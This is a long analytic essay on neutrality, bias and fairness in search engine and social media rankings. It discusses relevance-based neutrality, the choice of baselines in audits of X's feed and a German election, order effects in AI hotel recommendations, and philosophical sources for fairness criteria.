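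Overriding is avoidable. In his example, a search engine's operator supports a politician's party and buries an exposé about her, although it is what people searching for the scandal want. The operator could have ranked it near the top. The European Commission's case against Google was also about overriding, because the Commission accused the company of placing its own shopping service above more relevant rivals.

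This makes the definition useful to an auditor, who can apply it without first deciding what a good ranking would be. Suppose a third hurricane page scores 0.4 for topic and 0.3 for popularity, below the other two pages on both. If it comes first, no weighting of topic and popularity can explain the order. The auditor can sometimes catch a biased operator even when relevance doesn't settle the order. If a search engine puts the page with better coverage first when the operator owns that page, and the more popular page first when the operator owns that one, the same weights can't have produced both results. The operator would have to show that the queries called for different weights.

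An operator exposed in this way can no longer use a familiar excuse for biased results. The scholar Safiya Noble showed that searches for "Black girls" returned sexualised pages. In defence of search engines in general, Grimmelmann argues that some bias will come through from users and websites as long as search engines help people find what they want. Phillips-Brown answers that this defence doesn't cover a search engine that fails at its own task. On 19 July 2022, he found that four major search engines still returned sexualised results for "Filipina girls". These results might be relevant to someone looking for a date, but a student researching the role of Filipina girls in civil rights movements would find them useless.

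This answer is strongest if the search engine has, or could easily get, information about what the student wants. Often it has only a two-word query. If most people who type those words are looking for dating sites, an operator could say that putting those sites first serves relevance as well as any single list can, and the student's bad results would then not show that anything had gone wrong. To reject that defence, a critic has to explain how the list should balance the majority's purpose against the student's, or why it should serve a schoolgirl before a man looking for a date. Noble had good reasons to object to the results, but some of them concern how the pages portray women, which relevance does not measure.

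When relevance alone doesn't settle a ranking, the operator has to use some other value as well, so the complaint has to be about which value it used. Phillips-Brown imagines an operator that chooses how much weight to give popularity based on what saves money on computing power. If Black-run businesses tend to be less popular than white-run ones, they will fall in the rankings if a high weight is cheaper and rise if a low weight is cheaper. He suggests asking whether saving money is a legitimate reason for choosing a weight, and how the choice affects the people ranked, but he leaves the answers to others. Widely shared values may not be enough to answer these questions. *Did You Find It on the Internet?* argues that the principles critics usually propose for search engines conflict with one another and lead to incompatible rankings.

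An operator can still keep one type of value out of a ranking, which Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality. Hiring software could rank applicants without any racist, sexist or egalitarian value affecting the order, and a search engine could ignore who pays it. These promises are much easier to keep than a promise of complete neutrality. But applicants can still complain when such a promise is kept, because qualifications also have several dimensions. If the chosen weights put women at a disadvantage, women can point out that other weights would have been just as faithful to the aim.

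### Which aim a search engine should have

In December 2016, the top Google result for the query "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from Stormfront, an American neo-Nazi group, that listed ten reasons to think it did not. Google said that the appearance of hate sites in its results did not mean it endorsed their views, and that its algorithms used hundreds of factors to calculate relevance. It later demoted the page.

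Phillips-Brown thinks that the original result was correct for a search engine that aims only at relevance, because a false answer to a question is still relevant to it. If you ask whether there will be a full moon tonight and someone wrongly says yes, the answer is false, but it doesn't change the subject. When Google demoted the page for not being credible, it put truth ahead of relevance. That would be biased for a search engine whose only aim is relevance, but neutral for one that aims at results that are both relevant and credible.

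| Aim of the search engine | Denial page stays at the top | Denial page drops because it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Neutral | Not neutral |
| Relevance and credibility | Not neutral, if the operator keeps it there for the traffic | Neutral |

Almost everyone will prefer the search engine that demotes the page, because they think helping people learn the truth about a genocide matters more than giving them every page that bears on the question. Either search engine can be neutral in the sense of being faithful to its aim, so this preference rests on a moral judgement about which aim to pursue. An auditor could not find that judgement in the data from either system, even with perfect measurements.

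An operator could also avoid criticism by changing the aim. Phillips-Brown distinguishes what operators say their search engine is for from what they intend it to do. If an operator says its search engine aims at relevance but secretly uses it to protect one party, the public can accuse the operator of breaking its word. If the operator openly says that the search engine serves the party, that accusation fails, and only party members whom it protects badly can still say that it fails at its aim. Holding every search engine to relevance, as the task that makes it a search engine, would prevent this. But critics and operators would then have to agree on what that task is, and people who see a search engine as a conduit, an editor or an advisor already disagree about that.

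Some aims are precise enough to allow complete neutrality. A list meant to show the most recently updated page first needs no weights, and anyone with the timestamps can check it. The operator only has to explain why recency matters, which is easy for a page of football scores and hard for an encyclopedia. But combining two precise aims requires weights again. In one of Phillips-Brown's examples, a court wants a single score that combines the risk that a defendant will commit a crime if released with the risk that he will fail to appear for trial. If one defendant is slightly more likely to offend and another is slightly more likely to miss trial, even perfect predictions of both risks do not determine who should get the higher score.

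### Neutral intentions and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long debated whether the state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes between neutrality of intention and neutrality of effect. Neutrality of intention requires that a policy not aim to make one way of life more successful than another, or that it not rest on a judgement that one is better. Neutrality of effect requires that a policy not benefit some ways of life more than others, compared with some appropriate baseline.

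Patten thinks neutrality of intention permits too much. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion the official one only because they expect this to make citizens respect the government more. They do not want to promote the religion for its own sake and make no judgement about its worth, so their intentions are neutral. Most people would still say the state has taken sides.

Similarly, the operator of the search engine that chooses its weights to save computing power has nothing against Black-run businesses and may not know that its choice harms them. Its intentions towards them are neutral, but its effects are not. The engine isn't neutral by Phillips-Brown's definition either, because saving computing power is foreign to relevance. His definition is stricter than neutrality of intention, because it excludes every foreign value, including ones that favour nobody. It is also more lenient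 than neutrality of effect, because it allows any losses that follow from relevance itself.

Adam Raff's complaint about Foundem was partly about effects, and critics who can see only a website's fall in the rankings have little other evidence. But requiring a ranking to have no unequal effects is asking too much. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls's view that a state cannot be neutral in its effects, since its schools and other institutions inevitably influence which ways of life flourish. No ranking can be neutral in this sense either, because a page can rise only if another falls.

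Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, add that both ideas are hard to test, because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions and consequences are uncertain. They write about chatbots, and take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. One of their approximations is that a system should give nearly the same answer whatever it knows about the person asking. An auditor could test a search engine this way by sending the same query from many accounts. A high score would show that the search engine does not tailor its results to people's politics, but the test would also penalize a search engine for giving a pharmacist and a frightened patient different pages about the same drug. Whether that difference is a fault depends on what the search engine is for.

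Patten tries to defend neutrality by dropping the idea that it comes before all other values. The United States, he says, might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway simply to keep its friendship with Sweden. He thinks the state should be neutral because people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, which is itself a liberal value rather than a neutral one. This reason does not extend to ways of life that would deny others the same opportunity, and weightier considerations can override it.

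Someone who wants search engines to stick to relevance could similarly argue that people depend on them to learn about the world and cannot check what an operator has hidden. This is a good reason to object when an operator buries an exposé to protect a politician, but not to keep the Stormfront page at the top, since people who want to learn what happened are worse off when a denial comes first.

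## Bias and partiality depend on the baseline

Phillips-Brown holds that a ranking is biased if a value outside its aim affected the order. Outsiders can seldom find out whether this happened, so auditors tend to examine the results instead. They call a ranking biased when it leans to one side of a baseline, which is the ranking or distribution they compare it with. The same results can lean left of one baseline and right of another.

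### Definitions with and without unfairness

An early definition of bias explicitly relies on a moral judgement. In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) note that "bias" can mean mere slant, as when a shopper avoids damaged fruit, but they reserve the word for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. They count discrimination as unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity on grounds that are "unreasonable or inappropriate".

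Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased only if its discrimination is both systematic and unfair. If a random glitch ruins the credit rating of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, she suffers an injustice, but the system isn't biased, because the glitch could have hit anybody. During the Gulf War, a software error made Patriot missiles less accurate the longer their computers ran, and at least 28 people died. That error was systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum don't call it bias because it involved no unfairness. A credit program that marks down everyone with an ethnic surname meets both conditions. One that marks down people who never pay their bills is systematic but not unfair, because its grounds are reasonable.

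An auditor who repeats the measurement can test whether a pattern is systematic, but not whether the grounds for it are reasonable, so anyone who applies this definition needs an external criterion each time.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias without reference to unfairness, as any deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Calling either one morally biased also requires a view about how jobs ought to be distributed and evidence about why the gap exists. The standards can conflict. Developers of a system for allocating healthcare might deliberately train it on statistically biased data, which show the population as it should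 be, so that the system will be morally unbiased.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a related view, that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a review of his book of that name. Calling a referee biased criticises him for breaking the norm of impartiality, whereas calling a coin biased only describes how it departs from the standard set by fair coins, for example by landing heads too often. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this uncritical sense. If he is right, an auditor who wants to describe a ranking without criticising it should use another word, such as "lean".

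*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* shows the problem with switching from one sense of "biased" to the other. It points out that if "biased" means only that an algorithm predicts more accurately for some groups than for others, it doesn't follow that its owner should repair it or stop using it. That conclusion needs a further premise, that such differences are objectionable. The paper also describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Given the same data, some people will call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, and others will call it biased because it passes on an injustice.

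### Why partiality is about reasons

A charge of partiality adds to a charge of bias a claim about why a party did well. Suppose a football referee awards one team fourteen free kicks and the other six. The second team may have committed more fouls, or the referee may have stood where he could see fouls at only one end, in which case his decisions lean towards one team by mistake. He is partial only if he favoured a team for a reason that should not count, such as having supported it since childhood.

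The same promotion in a ranking can likewise have an innocent or a guilty explanation. A search engine might put a local newspaper first because people nearby want local news, because the newspaper paid, or because the operator's brother owns it. An experimenter with access to the system could tell these apart by removing the payment and seeing whether the newspaper drops, but she could not learn from this whether payment is an acceptable reason. Most people accept it in a slot marked as advertising and object to it in the ordinary results.

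Partiality may also be undetectable from the results. If the operator puts its own page first because it owns the page, and the page is also the most relevant, the list is identical to an impartial one, so an auditor who compares it with a baseline will find no difference.

### One page of news and three baselines

Suppose a search for a political topic returns ten news articles, seven of them from left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets have published 700 articles on the topic, and right-leaning outlets have published 300. Of these articles, 400 from left-leaning outlets and 100 from right-leaning outlets pass an accuracy test.

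| Baseline | Left-leaning share in the baseline | Lean of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 50% | Left by 20 points |
| All articles published | 70% | None |
| Articles that pass the accuracy test | 80% | Right by 10 points |

Each baseline can be defended. Equal halves suits someone who sees the page as a debate in which both sides deserve a hearing, although they have to explain why there are two sides and why one with little evidence deserves half the page. The share of all articles suits someone who wants the search engine to add no slant of its own. But publishers can change that baseline even if the search engine does nothing. If right-leaning outlets doubled their output to 600 articles, the left-leaning share would fall to 54%, and the same ten results would lean left by 16 points.

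The accuracy baseline suits someone who thinks that a news search should inform people. Right-leaning outlets might dispute the accuracy test. Even if they accepted it, they could say that readers should see what each camp believes, including its errors. Kelly observes that people's views about who is biased on a topic depend on their views about the topic itself, and this is likely to affect their judgments about which outlets are accurate.

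The 70% figure counts every position equally, which is already a choice. Under the logarithmic model of attention, the left-leaning articles would get 53% of the exposure if the three right-leaning articles were at the top of the page, and 80% if those three were at the bottom. Compared with an equal split, the page would lean left by 3 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second.

One page is also weak evidence of a systematic pattern. If a search engine drew ten articles at random from a pool split equally between left and right, at least seven would be left-leaning 17% of the time. An auditor could rule out luck by running a few hundred searches, which would establish the 70% firmly but would not change any of the three rows of the table.

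### Other search engines and the pool of items

In the early 2000s, Abbe Mowshowitz and Akira Kawaguchi proposed comparing one search engine's results with a baseline made from the combined results of a group of search engines. With this baseline, the auditor doesn't have to judge any page. The method is good at detecting an engine whose results differ from the others'. It would have flagged Google's treatment of Foundem, but Grimmelmann, who regarded Yahoo's ranking as just another opinion, would reject the baseline.

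However, it may be good for a search engine to differ from the others. If three search engines return 70% left-leaning articles and a fourth returns 50%, the average is 65%. Measured against that average, the fourth leans right by 15 points, although it is the only one that splits its results equally. If all four shared a fault, the comparison would show no bias.

Kulshrestha and colleagues (2017), who studied political searches on Twitter, instead used the items available before ranking as the baseline. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, quotes their distinction between bias in the data a ranking system receives and bias the system adds. In the ten-result example, 70% of the results are left-leaning, 20 points more than in an even split. The published articles are also 70% left-leaning, so the ranking adds no bias. If only 60% of the published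 articles were left-leaning, 10 of the 20 points would come from the published articles and 10 from the ranking.

This helps locate the cause of a lean. An operator whose pool of articles already leans cannot remove the lean by repairing its ranking formula, because the formula adds no lean of its own. The operator could still compensate for the pool, but whether it should depends on whether readers or publishers are owed a balance that the published articles lack.

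### Comparing feeds with the newest posts first

The usual baseline for social media is a feed of posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Twitter used such a feed until it introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, and it kept nearly two million daily active accounts on it as a control group. Huszár and colleagues (2022) used that experiment to study posts by legislators in seven countries and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more. Amplification means how much more likely people are to see a set of posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

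Researchers have since repeated the comparison without help from the platform, now called X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the two feeds of the same real users in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning or neutral ones.

The largest recent experiment on real users had a similar result and also shows how much depends on the baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

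| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative, among political posts only | 31.3% | 34.2% |

The algorithm moved political content about three points to the right compared with the chronological feed. But the algorithmic feed still leaned about 16 points to the left of an even split, with liberal posts nearly twice as common as conservative ones. Using the same data, a liberal could object to the shift to the right, and a conservative could object to the remaining lean to the left.

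Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) studied later feeds in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model operated each account as one of 14 invented people, whose politics and background came from survey and census data, and decided which posts to like and whom to follow. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed and were 23.3% more common in the algorithmic one. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of the chronological feed and were 6.1% less common in the algorithmic one, though that decrease could be due to chance. These accounts' algorithmic feeds therefore leaned right compared with both the chronological feed and an equal split between left and right. The two studies agree about the algorithm's effect but disagree about the resulting political balance of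 the feed, which is unsurprising because they covered different years and very different accounts.

The size of an effect also depends on how the auditor expresses the comparison. In relative terms, Morosini and colleagues found more amplification of toxic posts (39.2%) than of political ones (14.2%). But because toxic posts were rare, their share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, while that of political posts rose by about 5.4. Someone worried about abuse will quote the relative increases, while someone who wants less politics in the feed will prefer the percentage-point increases.

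### Whether the newest-first feed is neutral

A chronological feed favors people who post often, even though it seems a natural baseline because nobody's preferences about content go into it. If someone follows nine accounts that post once a day and one that posts fifty times a day, that one supplies 85% of the feed. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), which examined Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections, found that right-leaning accounts had chronological feeds further to the right than the accounts they followed. An auditor could therefore use the followed accounts as the baseline and find a lean in the chronological feed.

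In the same work, switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved the average politics of the authors people saw by 0.12 on the researchers' scale. Following a right-leaning set of accounts instead of a left-leaning one made a difference of 1.54, about thirteen times as much.

A ranking algorithm can influence whom users follow, so the accounts they follow are not an independent baseline. Gauthier and colleagues found that participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. An auditor who used these later feeds as the baseline would count part of the algorithm's influence as the users' own taste and so underestimate it. The change in whom users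 followed may also explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, while switching it on moved them in a conservative direction.

The two feeds also differ in more than their order. Morosini and colleagues point out that the algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so their figures describe the whole change from one feed to the other. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by January 2025 X was ranking both feeds algorithmically, with a preference for recent posts in the feed limited to followed accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* disputes that any neutral baseline exists and adds that moderation, account suggestions and business rules also shape what people see. All three would remain if a platform switched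 off its ranking formula.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue in *Making Amplification Measurable* that "amplification" is too ambiguous for use in law. Some people mean a comparison with another algorithm, some mean any distribution at all, and some mean that users had no say in what they saw. Publishing an algorithm's code does not remove the ambiguity. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) recounts in a survey of audits that X released its recommendation algorithm in March 2023. People who read the code could learn how the company ordered posts, but not what to compare that order with.

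The chronological feed is still a reasonable baseline. Users could choose it on X, so the comparison shows what they would get by switching. It is also the right baseline for measuring what introducing the algorithm changed. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which an engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before an election and nearly 80% after it, relative to a chronological control. A change of that size is worth knowing about, however much outrage one thinks a feed should contain.

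### What users want as a baseline

An auditor could also compare a feed with what its users would like to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and that these posts made users feel worse about that side. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. A platform could answer that clicks and likes reveal what people want better than surveys do. To choose between surveys and clicks as the baseline, the auditor has to decide whether a feed should serve people's considered wishes or their impulses.

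Researchers on recommendations disagree in the same way about "popularity bias", the tendency to recommend what is already popular. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, find three meanings in the literature. The term can refer to how popular the recommended items are, to how unevenly the system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue or to how far they depart from what a particular user has chosen before. For the last of these, one common formula is

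Popularity lift = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

Suppose a listener's past songs average 50,000 plays, on a service where the typical song has 1,000. If the service recommends songs that average 40,000 plays, it is pushing hits in the first sense. But its popularity lift is −0.2, so the songs are too obscure compared with this listener's history. An unknown musician who wants an audience has little reason to accept that history as the baseline. Schirmer and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon Music, prefer that baseline partly because small creators have little leverage over platforms, whereas platforms already care about their users' experience.

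### Eight German parties on X

Prama and colleagues audited X just before Germany's 2025 election. They created two accounts, had both follow 64 politicians spread almost evenly over eight parties, and saved the top 35 posts of the default feed every half hour for four weeks. They compared each party's share of the politicians' posts in the feed with its share of all posts by 436 politicians. The table adds an equal eighth for each party as a second baseline and, as a third, the number of appearances predicted from a post's likes, quotes and other engagement.

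| Party | Share of posts written | Share in the feed | Against posts written | Against an equal eighth | Against engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | +22.7 | +25.4 | More than predicted |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | +9.2 | −1.9 | More than predicted |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | −3.6 | −2.6 | Slightly more |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1.0% | −11.5 | −11.5 | No clear difference |
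| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | −18.1 | −7.3 | No clear difference |

The AfD is overrepresented on every baseline, which makes the finding about it the most robust in the study. The verdicts on other parties depend on the baseline. The BSW's share of exposure was over seven times its share of the posts written, but slightly less than an equal eighth. The CDU got less exposure than its share of posts predicted, and slightly more than its engagement predicted. The Greens look badly treated if exposure should depend on posting, and much less so if it should depend on likes.

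The number of posts a party writes is a weak basis for a claim to attention, since a party could make itself look neglected by posting twice as much. Engagement is also a doubtful basis. Elon Musk, who owns X, began to support the AfD publicly on 20 December 2024, and engagement with its politicians' posts in January was about double that of a month earlier. An auditor who adjusts for likes treats that surge as something the party earned. Some of the likes may also have come from bots. The adjustment is rough as well, because the statistical model explains only about 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared.

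Another possible baseline is each party's support among voters. That would suit someone who thinks a feed should mirror the electorate, but it would also keep new parties small. Prama and colleagues' numbers are useful to people on all sides of this argument, because anyone can compare the shares in the feed with the baseline they think is right.

### When list order sways a recommendation

The best evidence against the thesis that bias needs an outside criterion would be an influence that everyone condemns, whatever baseline they prefer. An audit of AI travel advice comes close to finding one. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve language models to choose one hotel from a set of five invented ones, using 3,024 sets in total. They randomized each hotel's rating, price and other features, as well as the order of the list.

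List order affected which hotel the models recommended. They recommended the second hotel 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often. A model that ignored order would recommend the hotel in each place 20% of the time, whereas these effects imply about 22% for first place and just under 19% for last. Being listed first helped a hotel as much as cutting its price by about $12 a night. Order had little effect on most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, had a first-place advantage of about 26 points. List position appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons the models gave for their choices.

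Probably no one would defend this. Travellers want the best hotel, hotels want to compete on what they offer, and an advocate of equal exposure would object as much as an advocate of merit. The experiment also supplies its own baseline, because shuffling removes any link between a hotel's place in the list and its quality. Someone who thinks a descriptive definition is enough can say that Baig and colleagues found a bias simply by measuring it.

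But they measured the effect of guest ratings by the same method, and it was far larger. Raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 made the models recommend it 31.6 points more often, and nobody calls that a bias. A defender of a descriptive definition can fairly reply that ratings carry information about hotels and a shuffled position carries none, which is a factual difference. The traveller asked which hotel to book, so a model that responds to position is making a mistake at its task. If "biased" means only "mistaken at its task", calling the model biased needs no moral premise. A search engine can be unfaithful to its aim in the same descriptive sense.

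The claim that the models treat a particular hotel unfairly is hard to support, because every hotel in the experiment was equally likely to occupy every place, so over many requests none would be at a disadvantage. Friedman and Nissenbaum would compare the position effect to the credit glitch that could have affected anybody. But the effect would systematically disadvantage particular hotels if the assistant received them from a website that sells the top place, or in alphabetical order, which would always give Hotel Arden an edge over Hotel Marlowe.

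Even a systematic advantage unrelated to quality is not always unfair. Stinson describes school boards near Toronto that assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically. The boards were late in hiring teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two more weeks for lessons to start. She also once supervised an exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where nearly all the students with Z surnames were Asian. They had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, and nobody lost anything. A landlord who offers a flat to the first suitable applicant also relies on a fact unrelated to who would be the best tenant, and many people think this is fairer than picking a favourite. A critic who condemns the effect of order on hotels but not on the queue for a flat needs the premise that hotels have a claim to compete on their merits.

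That premise is easy to overlook because so many people share it, but judging other results in the hotel audit requires premises that fewer people share. An environmental certificate made a hotel 11.6 points more likely to be recommended. Baig and colleagues say the models overweight certificates, because certificates matter less to human travellers. Someone who thinks people care too little about the environment could welcome the result. A visible reply from the management to guests' reviews had practically no effect, although such replies improve hotels' reputations with people. A hotel that answers every complaint might call that a bias against good service. These effects are the same kind of measurement as the effect of list order, but here people don't agree on what should count.

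Agreement still matters in practice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that in lawmaking, official guidelines and activism, people may press a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Requiring travel assistants to ignore the order of a list could probably pass that test, but requiring every page of political news to be half left-leaning and half right-leaning almost certainly could not, even if an auditor could measure compliance with both equally precisely.

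## Where the criterion can come from

Almost everyone would want a travel assistant to ignore the order of a list of hotels, but most disputes about ranking do not end in such agreement. In May 2013, researchers from more than a dozen fields met at New York University to discuss how algorithms govern people and how people might govern them. In *Governing Algorithms* (2013), a discussion paper for the meeting, Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz described algorithms as something of a modern myth and asked what algorithms actually do. Musiani, a participant, reports in *Governance by algorithms* (2013) that the three also asked who the arbiters of algorithms are, and whether designing an algorithm means asserting authority over more than the algorithm itself.

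Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who spoke there, recounts in his blog post *Occupy algorithms* (2013) one panel's concern that relevance has no objective definition. A search result that looks neutral still depends on hundreds of design choices that users never see. Musiani, following the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, adds that people present an algorithm's technical nature as a guarantee of impartiality, especially when its results are controversial. An operator who says "we rank by relevance" has given a reason for the order, but a critic can still ask why the engineers chose that version of relevance, and their answer will also need a reason.

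### The regress

Suppose an auditor reports that the search engine in the six-page example is unfair to small publishers, because they have 32.5% of the relevance but get only 22.5% of the exposure. The large publishers ask why she defined fairness as exposure in proportion to relevance, since the list is perfectly fair if fairness means sorting by relevance. She replies that pages of nearly equal relevance should get nearly equal attention. When they ask why, she says that publishers need readers to survive and that nobody should lose a living over a difference of 0.01 in relevance. They can still ask why a publisher's living matters more than the time of readers who want the best page first.

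The auditor might call a vote instead of relying on arguments. If each page has one vote, the large publishers win by four to two. If each class of publisher has one vote, the result is a tie. If a single company owns all four of the large publishers' pages and each owner has one vote, the small publishers win by two to one. She therefore has to decide whether to give votes to pages, classes or owners, which is one of the questions she wanted the vote to settle. Holding a preliminary vote on that question would require the same decision.

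A definition therefore needs a principle to support it, the principle needs a reason, and any procedure for choosing among principles must itself be fair. Ancient sceptics pointed out that such a chain of reasons either goes on for ever, returns to a claim it has already used, or stops at a claim that nobody defends. In practice it always stops, so anyone who has published a fairness score has relied on a claim they haven't defended, perhaps without noticing.

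Some stopping points are still much better than others. "Nobody should starve", for example, is much better than "my brother's newspaper should come first". But people who defend a definition should be able to identify the claim it finally rests on and explain who may challenge that claim. Researchers have tried leaving the claim for someone else to supply, taking it from a theory of justice, choosing it by a fair procedure, and keeping several rankings in use so that less depends on any one of them.

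### Leaving a slot for the judgement

In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues, including Hardt, published a definition of individual fairness with a deliberate gap in it. Hardt's slides on this work, *Fairness through Awareness*, start from the concern that certain attributes should be irrelevant when an advertiser, bank or school classifies people. The definition requires, for every two people x and y,

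D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Dwork and colleagues' definition of fairness requires a system to give similar people similar chances of each possible outcome. Applying it requires a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, which the mathematics does not supply. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose this measure or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision.

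The choice of d can change the verdict. In the earlier university example, applicants E and O have the same predicted result in science but total scores of 10 and 4. If d depends only on the science prediction, it is zero for this pair, and the university must give both the same chance of an interview. If d is the difference in total scores divided by ten, their chances may differ by up to 60 percentage points.

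The same thing happens with the six pages if the outcome is whether a page comes first. Each page's relevance is 0.01 below that of the page above it. If d equals the difference in relevance, neighbouring pages' chances of coming first can differ by at most one percentage point. The most relevant page can come first in no more than about 19% of searches, so a search engine that always sorts by relevance violates the definition. If d is a hundred times the difference in relevance, the same search engine satisfies it.

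Critics can object that the definition is empty until someone specifies d. If d is 1 for every pair, any system passes, and if d is 0 for every pair, only a system that gives everyone the same chances passes. All the moral content is in d, much as Westen thought that all the content of "treat like cases alike" lay in deciding which cases are alike.

Supporters can answer that openly leaving the measure of similarity unspecified is better than hiding an assumption about it. Whoever chooses the measure must use the same one for every pair, and cannot call two applicants alike when that helps a favourite and different when it does not. Engineers can also calculate how much each proposed measure d would reduce usefulness, so the parties know what they are arguing about.

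Engineers may still fill the gap themselves because nobody else does. Skirpan and Gorelick (2017), in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, find this problem in a related group of methods, some of which forbid a system to choose an option when a better one is available. An engineer writes the function that defines "better", and so gains considerable subjective authority. Skirpan and Gorelick think that anyone who calls a system fair is invoking an authority, which may be more or less legitimate. Marking the gap in a definition lets outsiders see where that authority lies, but people still have to argue about what should fill it.

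### Adopting a theory of justice

A theory of justice is an obvious source for the criterion, since philosophers have worked on what people owe one another for much longer than computer scientists have. In 2018 the computer scientist Reuben Binns surveyed political philosophy for this purpose. He asked, for instance, whether fairness means giving everyone an equal chance of a benefit or minimising harm to the worst off. Such a survey makes the options clearer but leaves the choice between them open.

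Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, chooses substantive equality, which aims to abolish social hierarchies in which some groups dominate others, over formal equality, which judges everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. A college that admits the applicants with the best grades satisfies formal equality, but if black applicants went to worse schools, it also passes that disadvantage on. Green thinks the usual mathematical definitions of fairness share this fault because they consider only the decision itself. They also lead to the conflict over COMPAS, where two attractive kinds of equality were incompatible because the groups reoffended at different rates.

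Green proposes changing the circumstances that make the mathematical conflict so damaging. The conflict would remain, but fewer people would have a serious complaint about it. Reformers can reduce the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm to people who do badly in it. If a high risk score led to a court date reminder instead of jail, unequal errors would matter much less. For a search engine, a similar approach might mean helping small publishers improve their pages or giving them other ways to reach readers.

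Applying Green's theory requires further judgements. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) points out that Green admits his theory involves "contested notions of what types of inequalities are unjust", as well as disputes about what proves that a social hierarchy exists. For example, someone must judge whether small publishers are a subordinate group or just businesses with fewer customers. A publisher that serves an oppressed minority has a much better claim under this theory than one that prints golf tips, even if their pages are equally relevant and get equal exposure.

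*Affirmative Algorithms* (Zhang, 2022) works through a more specific theory, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's relational equality. On this view, people are equal when they can deal with one another as moral equals in a democracy, even if they own different amounts. This rules out oppression, including domination and exploitation, and requires that everyone have certain basic capabilities. People need food and shelter as human beings, a basic education to take part in social cooperation, and equal voting rights as citizens. The theory doesn't require that everyone be good at cards, because a person's standing in society should not depend on that skill.

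Zhang applies the theory to risk scores like COMPAS, which was right about 60% of the time for both black and white defendants. Zhang argues that even if the errors were also equally common in both groups, wrongly jailing black defendants would do more harm on average, because many black neighbourhoods have already lost so many people to prison that everyone who lives there suffers. Zhang concludes that the fairest version of such a score would be more lenient towards black defendants.

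Another of Zhang's cases, closer to ranking, is an algorithm in Los Angeles County that decides which homeless people get housing when there is not enough for all of them. A lottery would give everyone the same odds but leave just as many people without a home, so relational equality requires more housing, however people are ranked. If the theory were applied to search engines, a low position would matter most where it affects someone's ability to live as an equal. For example, a job applicant ranked too low for any employer to see would have a stronger complaint than a low-ranked seller of phone cases.

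Zhang openly assumes that relational equality captures what matters about equality. Someone who thinks that courts must apply the same threshold to everyone can reject the conclusion by rejecting that assumption. Zhang replies that unequal treatment can be consistent with substantive justice, but this reply will not persuade a critic who cares most about procedure.

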